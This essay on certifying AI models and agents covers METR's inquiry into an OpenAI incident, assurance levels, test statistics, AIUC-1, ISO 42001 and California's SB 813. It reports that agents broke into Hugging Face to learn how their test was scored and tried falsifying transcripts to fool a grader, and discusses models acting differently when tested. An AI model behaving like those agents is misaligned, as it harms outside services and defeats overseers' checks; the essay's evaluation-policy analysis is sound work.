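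Wijk and colleagues are less sure of these findings than they would be with a simpler incident. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. A certifier of AI models that must search millions of pages of logs will face the same difficulty. It could use another company's model, though a developer may not want a rival's model to read its confidential records.

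### Money, access and permission to publish

METR depended on OpenAI in three ways, and they need different remedies.

Money was the least serious way in which METR depended on OpenAI. METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the credits as paying for the inquiry. That is fair for the computing costs, since the researchers could not have analysed so much material in six days without the credits. However, the credits could not be spent on salaries, and METR had no profit to protect. A certifier could remove this dependence by buying the credits itself.

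Access is harder to replace. METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. The researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they write that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. This shows that an evaluator can have something to lose by honestly failing a model even if it charges nothing. In the earlier model of an evaluator's choice, V was the value of the developer's future fees, but for METR it would be the value of future access.

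A central fund like Gujarat's would not solve this problem, because it could pay an evaluator but could not make the developer grant access. The evaluator would need access that did not depend on the developer's goodwill, and a certifier could make such access a condition of the mark.

Third, METR depended on OpenAI for permission to publish. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let METR publish thirty of them, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, saying they were commercially sensitive. It commented on several drafts, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

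METR's main protection was a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. If METR and OpenAI had failed to agree on how to describe an important omission, METR could have told readers so there. An AI certifier could require a statement like this with every evaluation, which would let a developer protect real secrets but make it harder to hide a bad result.

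When OpenAI (2026) announced the arrangement in July, it used the term "third-party assessment", which is more modest than the "independent investigation" of its August post. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

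The complaint about the terms is justified, but METR still reached its own conclusions under them. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's technical report disappointing and METR's far more revealing. The limits on METR's questions probably kept more from readers than the redactions did. Readers can see where a passage has been removed, but METR had no findings to redact on matters it had agreed not to examine.

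### Four levels of assurance

METR's report answers a few questions about one incident, but a certifier would want to know how far it could rely on an evaluation of a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. For each level, the table gives an example of what an auditor could say, what could still be wrong, and when Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that such audits would be possible.

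| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could say | What could still be wrong | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months. The auditor can query several versions of the model and read some internal documents | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The model has abilities that take more skill to bring out, or the company is hiding something | Already |
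| AAL-2 | Several months. The auditor also gets partial access to the model's internals, logs and records of decisions | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | There are problems outside the samples, or a sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years. The auditor has full access to the models and may examine anything | The auditor can see all major training runs, and none above an agreed size is hidden | Someone has compromised the monitoring equipment, or several parties are colluding | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
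| AAL-4 | Continuous. Several separate teams check hardware and make surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Someone has used an evasion technique that nobody foresaw | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

An assurance level measures how sure the auditor is of its findings, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. If a mark displayed the level prominently, buyers might easily mistake it for a safety rating and assume that a "level 3" model is safer than a "level 1" model. The certifier would have to prevent this confusion, for example by publishing the assurance level only in the full listing.

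The lower levels would not have protected anyone against a company like PIP. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor checks that the model it tested is the one the company has deployed, which would expose a simple swap. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, and could miss years of concealment. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3, where they also want someone other than the audited company to pay.

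They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. The credits METR used were therefore worth about as much as an AAL-1 audit. Many start-ups could not afford AAL-2, which is a good reason for a mark to require it only for the most capable models.

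METR's inquiry does not fit neatly into any of the four levels. The researchers saw unredacted transcripts and questioned staff, which is more than AAL-1 typically involves. But they had six days and a narrow set of questions, and they did not examine the company's safety practices as a whole. Their deep access to one incident gave them good evidence about it but little basis for vouching for OpenAI's other models.

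Staff of METR, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organizations could get more work if developers accepted regular audits. Even so, the paper acknowledges that the two highest levels are not yet feasible and that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

Developers describe the evaluator's job more narrowly. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, presents outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement internal teams' work "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and follow up problems as they find them. The difference matters for a mark because an evaluator that only confirms the developer's claims cannot report a hazard the developer left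 out.

### Rules for the evaluators themselves

AEF-1 is the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, according to Brundage and colleagues. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Brundage and colleagues also cite it for the principle that an evaluator's payment should not depend on the result.

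SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard when it assesses models before release. It tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and reasoning settings. This makes the evaluation more useful to a certifier, because the result applies to a model close to the one people will use. SecureBio has also published reports on its assessments separately from the developers.

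AEF-1 has two weaknesses as a basis for a mark. Evaluators wrote it for themselves, so an outside accreditor would still need to check that they follow it. Also, disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. If a hospital learns that an evaluator gets 60% of its income from one developer, it can't tell from that figure whether the evaluator was lenient with the developer's model.

Governments have begun to agree on how to run the tests. In July 2026 public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. Much of its advice would help a certifier compare results:

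- Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start.
- They should adjust their prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results only from a separate set. Otherwise they may tune the test to the model.
- They should record the exact model version, the company that served it, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on.
- They should report how uncertain the results are and keep full logs, so that others can check them.
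- They should read transcripts to see whether the model cheated, for example by finding the answers online.

The guidance covers only automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, research on whether a model helps people do harmful things, and how to interpret results. A model could therefore pass every test that follows the guidance without anyone having tried to break its safeguards.

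That is a reasonable place for the network to start, since new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Until that guidance is published, a certifier could use the existing guidance for record-keeping but would have to find rules elsewhere or write its own for most of the tests that matter to safety.

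### What 5,000 clean tests prove

Even a well-run test with perfect results leaves room for many failures. Suppose an evaluator runs n trials and the model has the same chance p of failing each one, whatever happened in the others. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the evaluator looks for the p at which a perfect run would be only 5% likely:

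(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 5,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If people use the model 10 million times in similar ways, the test result is compatible with about 6,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

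| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, the evaluator would have to run 30 million trials. Whether 6,000 failures would be acceptable depends on what they are. That is a small number if a chatbot is occasionally rude, but it would be a disaster if each failure gave someone working instructions for a biological weapon.

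A certifier also has to count how many times a developer attempts the test. A model that fails 0.06% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 5,000 trials without a failure. If its developer can take the test ten times with fresh questions and submit only the best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Allowing one failure in the 5,000 trials also weakens the result, because it raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, or roughly 9,500 failures in 10 million uses.

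### Why real use differs from the test

The calculation assumes that trials are independent and that real use resembles the test. Neither assumption holds for AI, and this usually makes the 3/n bound too optimistic.

Test questions often resemble one another. If an evaluator writes 50 harmful requests and rewords each one 100 times, it has 5,000 trials. But if the model responds the same way to every version of a request, only 50 of the trials are independent, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.06%.

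The incident at OpenAI is a more dramatic example. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Once some could communicate, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Anyone who counted them as 533 independent trials would have badly misjudged the risk.

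Failures can also cluster in situations that a test leaves out. The test at OpenAI contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that drove the incident also did an exceptional amount of reasoning. A safety test of short, solvable tasks would probably have missed the behaviour, however many trials it included.

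Deliberate misuse causes a different problem because attackers search for failures that ordinary users meet only by chance. Even if a model refuses 99.94% of harmful requests, an attacker can reword a request until one version works, then reuse and share it. The failure rate for that wording may then be close to 100%. Timed attacks by skilled testers are a better guide, but they cover only the testers who took part and the methods they knew at the time.

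Customers also change how they use the model after the test, connecting it to new tools or giving it longer tasks. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that even the same input can produce different outputs, depending on the model's version, its settings or chance.

Differences between testing and ordinary use can make a model look worse as well as better. OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards on its public products, which OpenAI's technical report says would have identified the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim, though they thought one set of safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave for an ordinary customer.

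The last problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and more trials cannot solve this. The International Network warns evaluators that clues in a prompt can have this effect. Evaluators can sometimes see a mention of the test in a model's written reasoning, but a model may also detect the test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure that.

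Some of OpenAI's agents found the research paper describing the test they were taking and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they experimented with falsifying the transcripts. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the effort could not have improved their scores. The episode shows that recent models can plan around what they think a grader will look at, though not that these agents could have recognised a disguised test, since they knew from the start that they were being tested.

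If a model recognises 90% of test questions as tests and always behaves well on those, only 500 of the 5,000 trials provide evidence about ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate in situations it does not recognise as tests then rises from 0.06% to 0.6%, or 60,000 failures in 10 million uses. If it recognises every test, the 5,000 clean trials put no limit on how often it fails in those situations. Evaluators can reduce the problem by building tests from real requests and checking the live service without warning, but they cannot yet be sure they have removed it.

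### What the mark could truthfully say

"Evaluated against X" would be the easiest statement to defend, because it is true as soon as the evaluator has run the tests, even if the model did badly. But it would make a poor mark, because buyers would assume that the model had passed, just as many people thought WebTrust's seal protected them completely against fraud.

"Safe" is much too strong a word. It suggests that the model will not cause serious harm no matter who uses it or how, even after an update or a new kind of attack. No number of clean trials can establish that. Even an auditor at AAL-4 would only confirm that a company had kept to particular limits, and somebody would still have to show that those limits were enough.

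"Met threshold Y" is the strongest of the three statements that an evaluator can honestly support today. The buyer learns that the model passed, and another evaluator can check the result by repeating the test. But its value depends on the threshold. A refusal rate is weak evidence of how the model would respond to determined attackers. Testing the model with its safeguards removed, as suggested earlier for open-weight models, is more informative because the result doesn't depend on the model refusing. Better testers might still get dangerous help from the model later, so this result needs a date too.

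The full statement might say that version 4.1 of the model, with its standard filters on, had no failures in 5,000 trials of test Y, which a named evaluator ran in March 2027 on the developer's second attempt. It should also give the assurance level and list anything the developer prevented the evaluator from examining or publishing. Since this is too long for a logo, the mark itself could read "Met threshold Y" and link to the full statement in the certifier's public list.

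## AIUC-1: a commercial certificate for AI agents

At least one company already sells certificates for AI products that pass its tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Its certificate, AIUC-1, covers AI agents but not the frontier models that many of them run on. AIUC also sells insurance for agents it has certified, and its founders say this gives it a reason to certify carefully.

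### What AIUC tests

An agent that handles refunds for a shop combines a model, often another company's, with instructions, access to customer records and a tool for sending money. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, argues that assessing the model alone cannot show whether such a system is under control. The same model does little harm in an agent that only answers questions about opening hours, but could lose the shop a lot of money in one that can issue refunds.

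The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC illustrates them with the example of an agent issuing an unauthorised refund. The company offering the agent restricts it to approved tools, limits its transactions and records what it does. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

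An outside auditor reviews the vendor's controls, including production code, settings and logs, according to Sensiba, one of the audit firms. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts, reviews the auditor's report and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats its technical tests and updates the standard every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents.

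The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to earn the certificate. The coding companies Cursor and Lovable have it too, according to CFO Dive, as does the accounting firm KPMG for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews its staff to record their expertise. More than 900 tests of KPMG's agent found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Even if 900 of them had been independent tests for the same serious failure, a clean result would only put the failure rate below about 0.33%, or 33,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that interviews accountants, but not for one that moves money. KPMG's head of responsible AI in the United States said the certificate did not "provide immunity from risks".

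Quarterly tests are frequent compared with the other schemes, but a vendor could still change its agent the day after a test and run the new version untested for three months. AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an agent after any change that could alter its risks, such as a new model, prompt, tool or permission. A certifier could require the same in its contracts with vendors. It would also need to specify what happens when an agent fails a retest, since Mindgard found no published procedure or grace period for AIUC-1.

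### The badge is not a registered certification mark

Certified companies receive a badge for their websites and sales material, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, also lets them add an "AIUC-1 AI Agent Trustmark" to their entries in its public registry. The Alliance contributed to the standard, so its listing is not an independent endorsement.

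The badge functions as a certification mark, but AIUC had not registered it as one by mid-2026. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* identifies AIUC as the trading name of Caliber Labs, PBC. A trademark directory's page on *Caliber Labs, PBC* lists eight American applications, all still pending. The directory's *AIUC Trademark* page describes one that covers the name for services such as developing AI standards and testing products. That application is in Class 42, an ordinary class for scientific and computer services, whereas American certification marks have two classes of their own. AIUC was therefore claiming the name for its own work.

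AIUC has no registered certification mark, so the four special grounds for cancellation do not apply to it. A vendor that met the standard but was refused certification could not threaten to have the mark cancelled for discrimination. AIUC could probably register a certification mark, because it does not sell agents and American trademark law lets a certifier sell insurance. To register one in Europe, it would also have to file its testing methods and sanctions for public inspection.

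### One company does most of the jobs

The table shows how AIUC-1 divides the work.

| Job | Who does it | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with advice from companies and security experts | Some of the advisers sell agents |
| Decide which agent and tools the certificate covers | The vendor | It can leave out the riskiest ones |
| Help applicants prepare | AIUC | It later judges the result of its own advice |
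| Review controls | An auditor that the vendor picks | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Attack the agent | AIUC | Each failure delays or loses a sale |
| Approve the auditors | AIUC | More auditors can bring in more clients |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC | It reviews evidence from its own tests |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC, with an insurer behind it | Certified vendors are its customers |

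In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser (2026) points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so vendors decide what to submit. A company could certify its customer-service agent and leave out the one that writes to its databases, much as TRUSTe's seal covered aol.com but not members.aol.com. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly retest results.

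Zeltser also worries about competition between auditors. Besides Sensiba, vendors can choose from firms such as Schellman, Coalfire, BDO and Grant Thornton. Auditors also competed over SOC 2, a report on a service company's security and other controls, and their promises of "fast and easy" work hurt its credibility. The security researcher Zack Korman objects more broadly that combining its roles gives AIUC a conflict of interest at every step.

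AIUC's design has one advantage over the system that failed in Gujarat. AIUC runs the adversarial tests itself, so vendors can't shop around for a lenient tester, although they can still do so for an auditor. This protects the tests only if AIUC is strict, and no outside accreditor checks whether it is. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC's staff also look for gaps in an applicant's controls and help to fix them. They may then find it awkward to fail a vendor they have told how to pass.

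In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants that governs SOC 2, began offering a review with AIUC that combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026)). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026)). Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports must follow their profession's independence rules, which could make the auditors' part of the work more reliable but would not separate AIUC's own roles.

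### Does selling insurance make AIUC careful?

Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings that the issuer pays for. The history of Standard and Poor's suggests that such ratings can drift upwards. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business discourages lenient certification, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Fortune reports that they model their approach on UL and on the crash tests that car insurers fund.

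The argument is sound in principle, and it applies to wrongful refusals as well as lax approvals. An insurer loses money on both, through lost premiums and claims respectively, whereas a certifier funded by fees mainly has a reason to approve.

However, a separate insurer bears most of the losses. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, and a licensed carrier issues them and pays the claims. Beazley is one insurer reported to have backed AIUC's policies. AIUC keeps a commission on each premium and may also earn a bonus when claims are low. A large claim would cost the carrier money, while AIUC would lose some or all of any bonus.

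Suppose, for example, that AIUC stands to earn $100,000 from certifying and insuring a vendor, and its tests reveal a fault with a 2% chance of causing a $10 million insured loss that year. The carrier's expected loss is $200,000. If the claim would cost AIUC a $1 million bonus, AIUC's expected loss is only $20,000, so it would gain by ignoring the fault. If the carrier would also drop AIUC after such a claim, costing it another $5 million in future business, AIUC's expected loss would rise to $120,000, more than it stands to earn from the vendor. The founders' reply therefore depends heavily on how closely the carrier watches AIUC. But carriers expect some claims, and one bad year might not make them suspicious.

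Insurance is also optional, and companies may buy it after they are certified, according to Mindgard. If a vendor is certified but doesn't buy insurance, AIUC loses no commission when the vendor's agent fails, although AIUC's reputation may suffer.

### Harms that insurance leaves out

AIUC issued ElevenLabs what it called the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. The policy covers data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact), according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). A business customer is likely to notice both harms and can put a price on them.

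Exclusions and limits matter just as much. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the company's later fundraising, advises directors to ask their AI suppliers who insures them and what the policy excludes. It summarises AIUC's pitch as the idea that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. Under a policy with a $10 million limit, the insurer would pay 5% of that loss and have no financial reason to care about the rest.

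Liability insurance also generally pays only when someone can show that the policyholder owes them money. The table applies this limit to a policy that covers hallucinations, data leaks and claims from people outside the company. That policy is broader than the reported cover for ElevenLabs.

| Harm from a certified agent | Would the insurer pay? | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| It invents a discount that the company has to honour | Yes, within the policy's terms | The company |
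| It leaks customers' medical records | Yes, up to the limit | The company and its customers |
| Swindlers use it to phone thousands of pensioners | Seldom, because few victims could identify the product | The victims |
| It ranks some groups of job applicants slightly lower | Seldom, because no applicant can see the pattern | The applicants |
| A flaw in a popular model makes hundreds of agents fail at once | Only up to the limits | Companies and the public |
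| It helps someone start an epidemic | Only a tiny share, if any | The public |

The standard does cover some of these public harms, in its safety and society areas. But Zeltser warns that these areas include requirements a vendor can satisfy with documents alone. When documents are enough, a weak safeguard might not fail a test or lead to an insurance claim. An AI safety mark would need its strictest tests for these harms, since its owner could not expect insurers to find the mistakes.

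AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If every insurer relied on AIUC-1, a flaw its tests miss could affect all their policies at once.

Insurance would be more useful if the carrier checked the certifier. The carrier has more money at stake than AIUC and could hire its own testers to repeat some of the attacks. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting frontier developers choose their auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that compulsory liability insurance would put insurers' own capital behind the risk assessments. AIUC-1 includes insurance but still lets vendors choose their auditors, and much of the capital at risk belongs to the carrier rather than AIUC.

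### Could AIUC-1 keep vendors out?

Insurance could also increase the harm a wrongful refusal does to a vendor. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are pulling back from AI risks. If AIUC-1 became one of the few ways to get cover, a vendor refused the certificate would also lose the insurance, and perhaps customers that insist on either.

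AIUC publishes no list price. Mindgard considers the certificate realistic mainly for large companies, which can afford the audit, the quarterly tests and the engineers to fix any problems found. A lighter test for agents that cannot spend money or access private data would help small vendors.

Companies that sell agents also helped shape the standard. Mindgard lists Microsoft, UiPath and ElevenLabs among those that supplied technical advice, and ElevenLabs then became the first company to pass. There is no evidence that any of them steered the rules against a rival, and a standard written without people who build agents would probably be worse. Buyers also have input, through a consortium that Sensiba puts at more than 250 security leaders from large companies. But the *Hydrolevel* case shows why AIUC should publish who proposed each requirement, especially when a quarterly revision can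 change dozens of them.

### ISO/IEC 42001: separate accreditors, but no test of the agent

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. A certifier first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether the company follows them, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Certification doesn't require anyone to test an agent by attacking it, so a company can pass and still sell an agent that leaks data.

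The standard separates the jobs that AIUC combines. ISO publishes the requirements, independent firms certify companies, and accreditors such as ANAB in the United States check those firms. The certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO (2025) added requirements specific to AI in ISO/IEC 42006. These came ten months after ANAB had accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier.

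ISO/IEC 17065, the equivalent rulebook for certifying products, would fit AIUC-1 more closely. Both rulebooks forbid certifiers from consulting for the clients they certify, and both require someone who did not carry out the assessment to make the final decision. If AIUC sought accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, an outside body would examine its impartiality, including any pressure from its insurance business. AIUC would probably have to stop helping applicants fix their agents. But it could still write the standard and charge vendors, and vendors could still choose their auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, because companies choose and pay their certifiers.

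### Nemko: a product seal based on paperwork

Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* goes on products that contain AI, but Nemko mainly assesses how the company developed them. It reviews risk management, data practices, documentation and human oversight. The mark lasts two years, with a yearly check. Certification typically takes from four weeks for a low-risk system to twelve weeks for a high-risk one.

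Nemko says that it does not yet test models for bias, accuracy or explainability, and that the mark does not include a full cybersecurity attack on the product. But it also advertises "independent verification" that the AI meets the highest standards of safety. A shopper who sees only the seal will probably assume that somebody tested the product. "AI development process reviewed" would be a more accurate label.

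Reviews of this kind can catch a company that keeps no records or has nobody responsible for risk. They would probably also cost a small company less than months of test attacks. But good paperwork is weak evidence of how a product will behave when even its makers may not be able to predict it.

### AILuminate: a label based on test scores

In February 2026 MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program. Developers will be able to run practice tests while they adjust a model, then an official test on private questions. MLCommons plans to turn the results into a risk label that non-specialists can use to compare models.

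Of the four designs, a benchmark-based label comes closest to a "met threshold Y" mark, because it would rest on measured behaviour and could apply to the model itself. It could also help new developers, since a start-up with no reputation could earn the same score as a famous company. But a benchmark would not show how an agent behaves once a customer gives it passwords and a budget, which AIUC-1 is meant to assess.

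If the practice tests resemble the official test too closely, developers can train a model to do well on both without making it safer in other situations. MLCommons could reduce this risk by writing the two sets of questions separately and publishing how many official attempts each developer made.

The programme's backers include Google and Microsoft, which develop models that the label could cover, as well as KPMG and Qualcomm. The backers provide money and expertise, but they also have an interest in which hazards count towards the label and where MLCommons sets the boundary between low and high risk. A small change in that boundary could move a rival's model into a worse category, even if every developer took the same test.

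## California's verification law: approved evaluators without a seal

No outside body checks whether AIUC tests AI agents strictly enough. California has decided to vet AI evaluators, but not to certify AI models. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, under which a state agency will designate expert evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs). He also signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law creates a seal, although SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private certificates that would have shielded developers from lawsuits.

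### A certificate that blocked lawsuits

The first version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If a certified AI product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer.

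Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill. In Fathom's *Open Letter*, scholars and researchers described the framework as a promising way to protect the public without stopping innovation. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but it had an interest in the bill because it hoped to become a certifier. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify, and three advocacy groups doubted that any organisation except Fathom could.

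Those groups opposed the bill, as did trial lawyers and the technology industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with a good standard, and that injured people should not lose their rights because of a bad one. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association, complained that the bill left industry out of the certifying bodies. The Chamber also thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague.

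The committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Immunity would also have attracted reckless developers more than careful ones. Suppose a certificate costs $500,000, and a careful developer expects $200,000 in claims while a reckless one expects $5 million. If the certificate blocks those claims, the reckless developer has far more reason to buy it. TRUSTe's seal attracted untrustworthy websites in much the same way.

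In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. An injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence. The committee approved the bill 10–0, but it stalled in the next committee. Fathom then planned to try again in 2026 with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

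### From a commission to an agency

The January 2026 version dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards. The commission would designate IVOs, which would still certify models and withdraw certificates, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Abundance Institute had joined the opponents. TechNet now complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives. This was a fair point, since developers would no longer get legal protection in return for the cost. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

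The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the more detailed plan the bill had by June. A seven-member commission would write two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and one for models that substantially exceeded it. IVOs would specialise in the higher level. Supporters now included the Omidyar Network, Children Now, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance liked that a public body would set and update the standards and independent experts would apply them.

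TechNet still opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. Legislators later removed the commission and its two levels of standards, and gave the Government Operations Agency a smaller set of duties.

The Assembly passed this final version 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and no senator voted against the changes. OpenAI supported both SB 813 and AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed both because they would create separate Californian rules while national and international standards were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

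| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | What those bodies do | Effect on an injured person's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Certify AI products | A certificate defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025, as amended | The attorney general | Certify AI products | A certificate creates a presumption of due care |
| January 2026 | A new commission | Certify AI products | None |
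| July 2026, as amended | An agency, using a commission's criteria | Assess products against standards above the legal minimum | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026, as signed | The Government Operations Agency | Assess the risks of AI products | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### What the signed law requires

The agency must publish its requirements for IVOs by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no deadline for designating the first one. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must prove their competence and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. The state will therefore review each evaluator's tests but does not have to write its own.

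In drawing up the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an IVO:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify suitable ways to measure them;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones;
- is independent of the developer it assesses, with no operational or management ties and control over its own conclusions.

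An IVO may charge the developer "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This stops a developer from promising a bonus for a pass, but not from choosing a more lenient IVO next time, which was the main problem in Gujarat. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic has proposed a stronger remedy, in which government money or a pooled fund would pay evaluators so that none depends on a single developer.

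The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs, taking account of breaches of standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The 2025 bill would also have let the attorney general remove a certifier if a product it had certified caused significant harm. Dropping that provision was sensible, because a product can cause harm even after a careful evaluation, and the threat of removal would have made evaluators avoid developers with unfamiliar products. The 2025 bill would also have made designations expire after three years. It is harder to see why that limit was dropped, since an IVO with outdated methods will now keep its status until the agency acts.

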